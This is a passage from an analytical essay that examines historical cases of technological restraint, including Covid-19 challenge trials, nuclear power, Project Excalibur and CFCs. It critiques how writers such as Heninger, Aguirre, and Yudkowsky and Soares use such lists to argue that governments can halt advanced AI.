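| Deaths avoided, world | 530,000–670,000 | 1.6–2 million |

AI Impacts gave worldwide figures only as "trillions of dollars" and "hundreds of thousands or millions" of deaths, so the last two rows show the completed multiplication. The ranges on its list correspond to the two-month version.

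Heninger's second estimate, which was much lower, compared American deaths in the first and second years of the pandemic. About 10,000 fewer people died each month in the second year, when vaccines were available, so having them two months earlier would have saved 20,000 American lives, compared with about 100,000 in his first estimate. Multiplying by six gives 120,000 lives worldwide. He thought both estimates were too low. The second is too low because people took fewer precautions after vaccination began, which hides part of the vaccines' effect.

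An outside estimate is also lower than the first method's result. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that found challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life, or 720,000 years for each month. Assuming ten years of life lost per death, approval two months earlier would save roughly 140,000 lives. The study's estimate was meant to be conservative.

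All these figures depend on faster approval leading to faster vaccination. That is partly true in rich countries, because the American government had paid companies to manufacture doses before approval. Many poorer countries waited for vaccines well into 2021 because manufacturers could not make enough, so an earlier trial result would have helped them less.

#### Whether a challenge trial could have been ready

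The two months also depend on researchers having finished their preparations by July 2020. Before they can test a vaccine this way, they must grow the virus to pharmaceutical standards, find a dose that causes only mild illness, and arrange isolation rooms and medical care. AI Impacts says this usually takes at least 12 to 18 months but could take as few as eight. Eight months from March 2020 is November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results. By AI Impacts' own figures, a challenge trial with full preparations would have saved no time unless researchers had started before most of the world recognised the emergency or had prepared in less than eight months.

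*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022) describes what the main institutions did. Johnson & Johnson was behind its competitors and feared that infections would become too rare for an ordinary trial, so it paid for a strain of the virus for challenge studies. The US National Institutes of Health ordered another as a last resort. Neither strain was ready in time to speed up vaccine development. British researchers began considering a study in February 2020, eventually received £33.6 million from the government, and infected their first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

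This history does not fit AI Impacts' explanation very well. Heninger puts much of the blame on institutional review boards, which Congress required in 1974 after a series of scandals in medical research. A board suffers if it approves a study that harms someone and gains almost nothing if it approves one that saves lives, so it has good reason to be cautious. This plausibly explains why challenge trials are rare in general. But in Rosenheck's account, no board turned down a Covid-19 challenge trial that a leading vaccine company wanted to run. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they did not intend to run one. Government money had made ordinary trials unusually fast, the virus was spreading widely, and an ordinary trial would give better evidence of safety.

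Ethical concern still affected the timing. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, referred to "multiple ethical issues" in May 2020, and officials did not ask for a study plan until July. If they had been more willing in March, the American strain might have been ready sooner. Jessica Flanigan, writing for Cato Unbound (2021), argued that boards and officials treated willing volunteers unfairly by discouraging such trials. The campaign group 1DaySooner had signed up 38,000 volunteers in 166 countries. The British team estimated that a healthy 30-year-old faced a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying.

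British ethics committees and regulators approved that study because they thought its value to society justified the risk, according to its defenders in a BMJ blog. The researchers gave the virus to 36 young adults. About half were infected, and none became seriously ill. In 2024 an international group announced a $57 million project to run challenge trials of vaccines that might block coronavirus infection in the nose and throat. Even before the pandemic, the FDA had approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 partly because of a challenge trial. A 2025 New Scientist editorial, *Human challenge trials have never been more popular*, argued for more of them. People have held back challenge trials less than the other two technologies.

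### What Korzekwa concluded from the cases

Korzekwa warned that he had written his summary more confidently than he believed it. His main conclusion is that social norms can create strong reasons not to pursue a technology, especially when they support enforceable rules. He doubts that Pfizer would have escaped with just a fine if it had defied the FDA and medical ethics by infecting volunteers, because doctors would have shunned the company and it might not have survived. An oil company could perhaps afford to cool the planet to protect its business, but its chief executive would look like a villain. Both examples are hypothetical, and Korzekwa acknowledges that governments break norms when they can do so secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Rosenheck provides some real evidence for his view, since she thinks a volunteer's death would have threatened Johnson & Johnson's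 reputation and public trust in vaccines.

Norms also differ from place to place. Politicians who propose a reactor face a hostile public in Italy but not in France. Korzekwa thinks scientists may have more influence worldwide, because they work across borders and politicians defer to what they take to be the scientific view. A scientific field can be small enough for one respected member to change it, as Crutzen did with geoengineering. This influence seems to have limits. Crutzen's essay led to many more papers, but he had not persuaded the indigenous leaders and city councillors who helped stop experiments in Sweden and California.

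Korzekwa calls memorable accidents and scandals "warning shots". Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. That study did not involve deliberate infection, so people can link a scandal to a practice even when the details don't match. Korzekwa couldn't tell whether such events change policy or just give opponents a good example for a case they would have made anyway. The drop in reactor growth after Chernobyl suggests that some do change policy. He adds that the effects are hard to steer, because Chernobyl was a reason to design reactors responsibly but much of the public took it as a reason not to have any.

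Korzekwa claims that limiting the use of a technology also slows its development. Manufacturers normally get better at making something as they make more of it, so each doubling of total production reduces the cost by a roughly constant percentage. He writes that nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants, builders had fewer chances to learn, and high costs discouraged further building.

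Building more reactors did not make them cheaper in the United States, at least while the rules kept changing, which is difficult to reconcile with the simplest version of this argument. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that construction costs across 107 American plants rose by about 115 per cent with each doubling of capacity. They also examined four standard designs separately, in case the average concealed some learning. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Korzekwa could reply that builders would have learned under stable rules, and an earlier study did find that repeating a design reduced costs in both France and the United States.

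The claim fits geoengineering better. Opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but showing that would require experiments. Korzekwa is less sure about challenge trials. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and he only supposes that they would be better at running them now if they had run more. The slow preparations in 2020 support this somewhat, because researchers with more practice might have had a strain of the virus ready sooner.

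### Who would have received the value

All three cases involve large benefits, but Korzekwa mainly doubts that the decision-makers would have received much of them. Even a large country would get only a small fraction of the worldwide benefit of geoengineering. Many of the benefits of nuclear power come from preventing deaths from air pollution, and a power company earns nothing by preventing those deaths.

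Korzekwa and Heninger disagree about how much vaccine makers stood to gain from challenge trials. In the case study, AI Impacts says that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling two months earlier, since each had tens of billions in revenue and profit margins of at least 25 per cent. Korzekwa isn't convinced, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so earlier approval might mostly have brought the same payments forward. A company that won approval two months before its rival could have gained extra orders, but its rival could have run a challenge trial too.

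Companies and governments could have captured some of the value. Korzekwa notes that switching from coal to nuclear power could save Americans tens of billions of dollars a year in direct costs, somewhat more than the $16 billion in the case study. Drug companies spend billions on trials every year and would like to spend less. Governments also try to produce benefits that no company could sell, such as by subsidising solar panels and paying for research on obesity. An official responsible for public health may have been tempted by the chance to save lives, even without a financial reward.

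Outsiders can't easily tell how strongly governments were tempted to build nuclear reactors. Governments accepted thousands of deaths from air pollution rather than build them. They may have badly wanted to prevent those deaths but had a stronger concern about reactors, which would be the kind of resistance to temptation AI Impacts was looking for. Or the deaths may have had little influence on the decision, in which case there was little temptation to resist.

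## Later lists used to argue that AI can be halted

AI Impacts had set out to learn when people resist a tempting technology. From 2023, several writers went further, using similar cases to argue that governments could stop the development of advanced AI. Heninger was one of them. In October 2023, about six months after his case studies came out, AI Impacts published his post *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to people who thought a long halt to AI would end in disaster or tyranny.

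### A forecast from 1978

Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that nobody would build a new nuclear power plant in the United States until 2023. The listener would have been very surprised, because five years earlier the Atomic Energy Commission had projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. They might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state was coming. Instead, regulators tightened the rules until new plants no longer made economic sense. Nuclear power levelled off at about 20 per cent of electricity, and other industries kept growing.

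Heninger thinks people who expect catastrophe from a halt to AI are making the same mistake as his imaginary listener. One of them, Scott Alexander, gave AI about a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world, but thought that without it there was more than a 50 per cent chance of people ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help. Two others, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, feared that enforcing a permanent ban would take a world government or a worldwide police state, because research could otherwise move to countries with looser rules, and better algorithms might eventually let somebody build AGI on a personal computer.

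The thought experiment is a little misleading, as Heninger admits in a footnote. Work began on the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina in 1978, and work on a reactor at Vogtle in Georgia ran from 2013 to 2023. Dozens of other reactors were already under construction in 1978, and many opened over the next decade or so. Someone living through those years would have seen the industry grow before it stalled. But this doesn't undermine Heninger's main point that a country can stop starting new nuclear plants without anything terrible happening to the rest of its economy.

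To answer the worry that research would move abroad, he also argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. These clusters are so hard to build, he says, that when regulation destroys one, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so it should be easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading.

His evidence is that countries still building nuclear plants use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, produces 2 megawatts of heat, while the American reactor it imitates produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s. This is fair for the basic types of reactor, but engineers kept improving them. The Vogtle reactor that ends Heninger's 45-year gap is an AP1000, a design that American regulators first certified in 2006.

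Heninger also points out that Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but that their vaccines were less effective. He says this was because the best medical research was still in the West. If so, strict rules had not driven the research away, but they hadn't stopped it either, since Western companies produced very good vaccines in less than a year.

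### The cases Heninger added

Heninger went on from his three case studies to other technologies, which he treated more briefly.

Heninger found the evidence on nuclear weapons mixed. About ten countries have them, far fewer than could, and by his count only the United States and France developed them independently. That count depends on how much outside help is allowed, since some French scientists had worked on the wartime Allied atomic project. He also thinks that test bans probably helped stop bombs from becoming more powerful, because the largest explosion ever was in 1961. Another likely reason is that missiles became more accurate, so armed forces had less use for enormous warheads.

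Biological weapons have some of the strongest treaties and taboos against them, and Heninger notes that no country openly has a programme to develop them. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed the treaties and carried on anyway, which he calls a problem with the example. The problem is serious because the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, and a similar programme today might also be missing from the record. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of having one. The case shows that a treaty and a taboo can make a technology shameful and perhaps discourage most countries from pursuing it, but not that they can stop a determined major power.

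Heninger's remaining cases vary a great deal in quality.

| Case | What Heninger says | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic gardening | Proposed but not developed | Wrong, since plant breeders have used it widely |
| Nuclear explosions in construction | Proposed but not developed | The United States and the Soviet Union both tested the idea, the Soviet Union with more than a hundred explosions |
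| Project Orion, a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions | Proposed but not developed | True, though nobody knows whether it would have worked |
| Cloning the most effective soldiers | Never done | True as far as anyone knows, but there is no sign that an army wanted to |
| Genetic modification of people | Done by one researcher, before his arrest | Broadly right, and one of the stronger cases |
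| The Ming dynasty's treasure fleets | China's decision to stop them delayed colonialism by about 50 years | Heninger is unsure whether colonialism counts as a technology |
| Bell Labs, the telephone company's research centre | Its decline after an antitrust case may have prevented some inventions | Nobody can name the missing inventions, and nobody decided against them |

The Bell Labs case is the furthest from technological restraint, because the US government was breaking up a telephone monopoly and any loss to research was a side effect. The case still supports Heninger's view that centres of innovation are fragile.

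His post leaves out some of the qualifications in his own case studies. He writes that opposition to geoengineering has prevented "even research from being done", although his study found a shortage only of outdoor experiments. He also writes that regulation has almost eliminated human challenge trials, which his study described as slowed but not stopped. He links to the fuller account on AI Impacts' wiki. He cites no sources for several of the new cases, including the cloned soldiers and the treasure fleets.

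He cautions that most technologies face no ban, that effective bans don't happen by default, and that those that work take "a concerted effort". He says he aims only to give enough history to make his intuition plausible.

### Pauses of about fifty years

Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. He considers this evidence useful for judging whether a pause could last a century, but much less useful for judging whether one could last a thousand years.

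The figure partly reflects when he was writing. Several of his main cases began in the 1960s or 1970s and had not ended by 2023, so they could not yet have lasted much more than 50 years. Their eventual length is unknown. The word "global" is also too strong for nuclear power, the case he describes most fully, because France and China built large numbers of reactors while the United States did not.

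Barnett had allowed that gradually tightening regulation might pause AI research for 50 years without a new kind of government, but he expected a thousand-year pause to need something more dramatic. He and Heninger therefore differed little over the period for which there is evidence. Heninger doubts that a police state would sustain the longer pause any better than ordinary regulation. Either would have to persuade each new generation to maintain it, and he thinks an institution that is good at persuading people is more likely to survive than one that depends on force.

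### Whether protest has stopped a technology

Also in 2023, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests looked for cases where activism had helped hold back a technology. The researcher was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who asks in his book *The Coming Wave* whether people have ever said no to a technology. He answers that general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity spread by default. The Ottoman Empire went without printing presses until 1727, and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way.

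The researcher accepted that this might be true in the long run, but said that even a short pause in AI could matter. The researcher also thought Suleyman had chosen the wrong comparison, because individual tinkerers developed many of the older general-purpose technologies, while a few very large companies are building advanced AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Better comparisons would be technologies that had similar commercial and political forces behind them and opponents with similar motives.

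The cases fell into six groups: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The researcher estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels its geoengineering test flight | 30–60 |
| British researchers cancel the SPICE balloon test | 10–30 |
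| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Arms control treaties follow | 5–15 |
| Britain changes its climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs at home, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |
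| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |

The first version of the post used a different measure. It started from 100 per cent, because the outcome did happen, and subtracted the chance that it would have happened without protests. A reader pointed out that this exaggerates the effect, because an event that occurs was not necessarily certain beforehand, and protests might even have made it less likely. The researcher then redefined the effect as the chance of the outcome with protests minus the chance without them.

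Genetically modified crops are probably the most useful entry. No disaster had set the public against them, and the companies behind them had plenty of money. Biotechnology firms spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Yet European opinion turned against the crops within about three years, and by 1999 new approvals had effectively stopped. Protesters talked mainly about injustice and attacked particular companies, especially Monsanto, rather than warning about risk. European farmers still grow very little of these crops, though Europe imports them.

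Sweden is a good addition to Maas's count of abandoned nuclear programmes. By the late 1950s it was able to build a bomb, and it formally gave up the programme in 1968. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and public opinion had moved against the weapon. But the government also thought a small arsenal would deter little and might draw Sweden into a war, and it wanted the money for the welfare state. These other reasons are why the estimate for protest goes as low as one point.

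The fossil fuel entry uses a loose sense of "saying no". It has the highest estimate in the table, but the outcome is a change in British policy, including a net-zero emissions pledge that came one to three years earlier than it otherwise would have. By the researcher's own figure, fossil fuels still supplied 84 per cent of the world's energy. The post also makes at least one clear mistake in saying that Italy never introduced nuclear power.

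The researcher acknowledged that each case had received only a few hours of work and asked experts to correct the post. The post leaves out the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner. The US Senate cut off its funding in 1971 after more than 30 groups had lobbied against it, but the researcher thought technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more. The post gives a similar reason for leaving out the American programme to use nuclear explosions in construction, which is on Heninger's list.

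### A number for the chance that people slow AI

Most of these writers argue only that a halt is possible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate how likely one is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for an AI forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and weren't campaigning for a halt. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

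By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to go right for it to arrive by 2043, estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 per cent.

The first 0.7 is the chance that human regulation does not derail AGI, and the 0.9 after it is the chance that early AGI systems don't cause a delay themselves, for example by warning people of the danger. The paper therefore gives a 30 per cent chance that people stall AGI beyond 2043 if the technical obstacles are overcome, and a 37 per cent chance that either people or AI systems do.

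To support this part of the forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list technologies that people never invented or never fully used. They name biological weapons since about the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and human embryo editing since about 2017. Less familiar examples are genetic tests sold directly to Americans, which they say were held back from 2013 to 2017, and oil in Venezuela, Canada and Libya, which those countries extract slowly relative to their reserves. They also list the wheel in Mesoamerican civilisations and iced drinks in Europe.

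The list has no cited source, and some entries are weak. Mesoamerican people did make wheels, for small figures that may have been toys, but they had no large animals to pull a cart. The date for biological weapons is also hard to understand, because the United States kept producing them until 1969 and the Soviet Union for much longer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the 30 per cent a guess, and did not derive it from the list by counting how often people had stalled comparable technologies. The examples show only that the chance isn't zero. They went as high as 30 per cent because AGI would threaten jobs and national security, putting governments under heavy pressure to act, and because so little time remains before 2043 that even a short delay could be decisive. They went no higher because AGI promises large benefits to the economy and to people's lives.

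The estimate also has little effect on their conclusion. Had they been certain that people would not interfere, the total would have risen from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent. The cost of running the systems matters much more, and they gave it a 16 per cent chance of falling far enough. For someone who hopes to halt AI, the more relevant result is that two forecasters who accepted the historical examples still thought it more likely than not that people would let AGI go ahead.

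### Aguirre's list and his footnote

By 2025, lists of this kind had become short passages in works that call for a halt. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He proposes hard limits on the computing power used for any AI system, and strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once.

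In his summary, Aguirre writes that governments can set limits on AI, and he lists areas where people have already set them: nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction, weapons in space, processes that damage the environment, human bioengineering and eugenics. He gives no dates or sources for these. Most are examples of limits, as he says, but a limit can still allow a great deal. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, yet four countries have since destroyed satellites in tests of anti-satellite weapons. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people before they gave up eugenics, so governments did not hold it back in advance.

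Aguirre gives a more careful version in a footnote much later in the essay. He writes that armies could probably have developed cloned or genetically engineered "supersoldiers" but chose not to, rather than being stopped by others. He adds that the record "isn't great" for preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. He builds his own plan around this caveat. The United States and China would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and only then would a treaty assure each that the other was keeping to the decision.

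The summary gives the list without the footnote, so a reader might conclude that the world has often stopped powerful states from getting what they want. The closing chapter of Keep the Future Human uses even more confident language, calling the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

### Regulation as proof that people can stop a technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their online supplement includes a short answer to sceptics, *Can a technology really be stopped?*. The journalist Garrison Lovely also made the argument in a Guardian article that year.

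Yudkowsky and Soares begin with nuclear fission, where private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. They add that the United States strictly regulates new drugs, housing, television and radio, accounting, childcare, pest control and farming, and that every state requires an exam for hairdressers. They cite no sources for these claims.

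The list is much looser than Grace's, which already included rules that only made her survey harder to run. Licensing exams may raise the price of a haircut, but they haven't stopped hairdressing. Housing, childcare and farming are also widespread in America. Only nuclear power comes close to answering the question in the title, and even there the existing American plants kept running. The other entries support the milder claim that governments often make an industry slower and more expensive.

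Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike Aguirre, think much of the restraint on their list was a mistake. They believe the FDA kills far more people by delaying drugs than it saves, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry. They say it would be tragic and absurd to restrain medicine, housing and energy but not a technology that would kill everyone. Some readers of the 2023 survey of protests reacted similarly, because they supported nuclear power and genetically modified crops and thought the protesters had been wrong.

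A mistaken ban is still evidence that governments can hold something back. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about these cases, governments tend to restrain a technology when it frightens voters or when restraint suits established businesses, without weighing the danger very well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this, conceding that people associate nuclear power with bombs and AI with helpful chatbots. They see the public's failure to understand the threat as the main obstacle.

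### The entries that keep returning

| Entry | Heninger | Survey of protests | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Aguirre | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | As "nuclear technologies" | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, as mixed evidence | Yes | No | Among weapons of mass destruction | In passing |
| Biological weapons | Yes, noting Soviet cheating | No | Yes | Among weapons of mass destruction | No |
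| Cloning or genetic alteration of people | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medicines, vaccines or medical tests | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geoengineering | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Nuclear power is the only technology on all five lists. This agreement adds little evidence, because several people will think of a well-known example whether or not it is a good one. Only Heninger had studied the case at length, and his American figures do not establish how much of the rise in costs was due to regulators. The survey of protests also has some connection to the earlier research, since Maas commented on a draft and the survey repeats his examples of the Soviet computer network and the electric car. The other three works give no source for their lists, so a reader who doubts an entry has to research it from scratch.

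## What the lists count as restraint, and what they leave out

Maas, Grace and AI Impacts each set different conditions for counting a technology as held back. Later writers mostly gave examples without saying what would qualify.

| | Maas | Grace | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason required | Almost any | Concern about safety or ethics | Concern about harm that would not fall directly on the actor |
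| Value required | Strategic promise, with no minimum | Substantial economic value, by her own guess | Substantial value that the actor might have expected to capture |
| Delay or permanent halt | Indefinite withholding by definition, though delays are included | Drastic slowing is enough | Partial resistance is enough |
| One country or the whole world | One country is enough | Not specified | "Some countries" is enough |
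| Depth of investigation | Usually a clause per entry, with subjective ratings in the longlist | Usually a few words per entry | Three case studies, with the rest not investigated |
| Number of entries | About 20 in the essay and 160 in the longlist | Ten | 14, plus three under other motives |

Most of the technologies in Maas's first group eventually arrived, so they don't meet his own definition. They would meet Grace's looser condition if caution had caused the delay.

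The numbers in the last row can't be compared, because the compilers divided their entries differently. Grace counts all of medical research as one entry, and AI Impacts puts nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a single entry with land mines. Maas names three separate American missile-defence projects: Excalibur, Zenith Star and Brilliant Pebbles. If Grace had divided medical research into individual drugs and vaccines, her list could have had hundreds of entries without any more evidence.

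### Which entries the lists share

The next table compares Grace's list and AI Impacts' list with the technologies that Maas named in his Verfassungsblog essay.

| Compiler | Entries |
|---|---|
| All three | Nuclear weapons, biological weapons |
| Grace and AI Impacts | Nuclear power, geoengineering, fracking, genetically modified organisms, genetic alteration of people, recreational drugs, slow trials of Covid-19 vaccines, studies burdened by ethics and data rules, chemical weapons |
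| Maas and AI Impacts | Excalibur |
| Only Maas | The flying shuttle, sawmills, electric cars, Japanese firearms, neural networks, the 10-gigaton bomb, radiological weapons, weather control, OGAS, Project Westford, hovertrains, nuclear-powered aircraft and several others |
| Only Grace | Strep A vaccines, human cloning, gene drives, early recombinant DNA experiments, fields that carry a stigma |
| Only AI Impacts | Chlorofluorocarbons, nanotechnology, airships, dietary restrictions, nuclear explosions in construction, land mines, the AI winters, the wartime delay in nuclear weapons research |

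The only entries on all three lists are weapons, and they are not especially reliable examples of restraint, because Grace doubts how useful they were and the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. Apart from weapons, Maas's and Grace's lists have no entries in common. He looked mainly for projects that could have given a state an advantage, while she looked for products and research that could have made money or saved lives.

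### Project Excalibur

Excalibur is the only project that two compilers explain in conflicting ways. Maas says it ended because of concerns about risk and treaty commitments, while AI Impacts lists it under a separate heading for cases of neglected self-interest.

The plan was to surround a nuclear bomb in space with about 50 thin rods, each pointing at a different Soviet missile. When the bomb exploded, its X-rays would energise the rods, and each rod would emit a powerful X-ray beam just before the explosion destroyed it. One bomb could in theory stop dozens of missiles hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

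Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes the project's rise and fall. Physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, tested two versions of the laser in an underground nuclear explosion in November 1980, and both appeared to work. Edward Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood then promoted the idea to the new Reagan administration, but not everyone there believed them. Soon after Reagan announced his missile-defence plan in March 1983, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's top official for new weapons, said there had been no breakthroughs. He thought the X-ray laser was still mostly an idea in Teller's and Wood's heads, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

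A test in December 1983 looked like another success, but physicists found a flaw in how Livermore had measured the beam. The bomb's heat could make the instrument's reflectors glow, so some of the recorded light might not have come from the laser. In December 1985 the scientists used a different kind of reflector and found that the beam was dimmer than they had thought. They also failed to focus it, and an unfocused beam would have been too weak to destroy a distant missile. Work on the laser as a weapon had largely ended by 1988, although underground tests continued.

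Treaties were an obstacle, because the United States had agreed not to explode nuclear weapons in space, station them in orbit or deploy missile defences there. But Hecht writes that such objections didn't stop Reagan and Congress from paying for the research. Supporters of the laser also proposed getting around the ban on orbiting weapons by launching the bombs from submarines only once an attack had begun. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep its missile-defence research in the laboratory for ten years, but Reagan refused.

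The best evidence for Maas's explanation is Reagan's attitude. According to Hecht, he supported research but resisted putting a new generation of nuclear weapons in space, because he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. His resistance might have become an important act of restraint if the laser had worked, but he never had a working weapon to refuse.

The budget also counts against the idea that the government held back out of caution. Spencer, Walter and Baird (1993), in *Ballistic Missile Defense*, reviewed spending on beam weapons for Congress. In 1984 the Pentagon's missile-defence office planned to spend $136 million on nuclear-powered beam weapons over five years, and by 1993 it had spent $138 million. It had spent about $800 million less than planned on beam weapons as a whole. These figures exclude spending by the Energy Department, which carried out the nuclear tests. Still, if officials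 had been backing away from the nuclear option because of its risks, they would probably have cut its budget more than the budgets for other beam weapons.

The spending was partly meant to assess what the Soviet Union might be able to build. Soviet scientists tested X-ray lasers with nuclear explosions in 1987 and later said the lasers worked. Neither country deployed one. Spencer and colleagues note that beam weapons of every kind became a lower priority for the United States after the Soviet Union broke up.

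A policy of restraint did end the experiments. In July 1992 the Energy Department cancelled the final scheduled test under a new rule that limited nuclear tests to improving the safety and reliability of weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992). By then, researchers had tried for twelve years without showing that the laser could shoot down a missile.

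AI Impacts was therefore right to leave Excalibur off its list of resisted temptations. Its alternative heading doesn't fit either, because the United States does not seem to have given up anything useful. Excalibur fits best among the technologies that Maas says governments dropped because they seemed unworkable or too expensive. Maas could keep it on his list with that explanation, but Grace's condition would exclude it.

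### Eight entries and four tests

Excalibur fails the first of the four tests for whether a case bears on slowing AI. The table shows the first test that each of eight entries fails.

| Entry | Feasible? | Strong incentive? | Held back? | Out of concern about harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur | No | | | |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Not as a useful weapon | | | |
| 10-gigaton bomb | Probably | No | | |
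| Airships | Yes | Only briefly | | |
| Recreational drugs | Yes | Yes | Not by illegal makers | |
| Dietary rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes, in a simple form | Yes, for some | Yes, with one known exception | Yes |
| **Entries left** | **6** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

Several of the eight are borderline, so the result doesn't mean that only a quarter of all the entries would survive.

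The 10-gigaton bomb is probably the most frightening entry on the lists. Maas says Teller's plans for it were never carried out but doesn't give a reason. The physics was probably sound, since designers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful by adding stages. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of 1961, was designed to yield 100 megatons and weighed about 27 tonnes. At the same ratio of yield to weight, a 10-gigaton bomb would weigh about 2,700 tonnes, several times as much as the heaviest aircraft ever built.

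A bomb that size would also be an inefficient way to destroy targets. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's yield. A 10-gigaton bomb has 10,000 times the yield of a one-megaton bomb, but by this rule its blast would reach only about 22 times as far and cover about 460 times the area. Ten thousand one-megaton bombs, spread out, could cover more than 20 times as much ground as the single bomb with the same total yield. A government might still have wanted the giant bomb as a threat to destroy everyone, itself included, which would put it close to the worthless machines in Grace's comparison.

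AI Impacts lists airships without a date, an actor or a reason. The entry probably refers to the end of passenger flights after the German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people. The danger came from hydrogen, and the United States, which controlled most of the world's helium, refused to sell Germany the safer gas because it feared military use. Concern about harm therefore helped to end the flights. But an airship took two or three days to cross the Atlantic, and from 1939 passengers could cross by aeroplane in about a day. Airships would probably have lost most of their customers within a few years even without the fire. Companies have been free to build helium airships ever since and have built very few, which suggests that it takes little restraint not to build them.

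Recreational drugs easily pass the first two tests, because people will pay a great deal for them. Bans seem to have kept drug companies, the best-equipped developers, from developing new ones. But illegal laboratories have continued to do so, and by the end of 2023 the European Union's drugs agency was monitoring more than 950 new psychoactive substances.

Dietary rules are an odd entry because people don't usually think of food as a technology, though pig farming could count as one. They are also among the most successful examples of people giving something up. Many Jews and Muslims have avoided pork for well over a thousand years, while their neighbours often ate it. Some anthropologists argue that pigs were hard to keep in the dry climate of the Middle East, so the first people to follow the rule may not have lost much. Their descendants in wetter places gave up more. But most followers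 obey out of religious duty, not because they think eating pork would hurt anyone. Jains, by contrast, avoid meat so as not to harm living things, and AI Impacts would have a better case if it listed their practice separately.

Chlorofluorocarbons pass all four tests and are the closest thing on any list to worldwide restraint. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans for about half a century before scientists showed that they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them under the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined. Rich countries had almost entirely stopped making them by 1996, and poorer ones by 2010. There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions, which they later traced largely to eastern China, but these fell after the discovery became public. Neither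 Maas nor Grace includes the gases, and AI Impacts never investigated them.

The main weakness of the ozone example is that people gave up much less than the value of refrigeration. Chemical companies had developed substitutes, and some expected to profit from selling them. Heritable gene editing has a similar weakness, because embryo testing is usually a good substitute. Neither of the two remaining entries would clearly pass a fifth test that required people to give up a technology with no good substitute.

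Without the fourth test, which is not needed to challenge technological inevitability, dietary rules count as well, and three of the eight entries remain.

### Missing periods, places and failures

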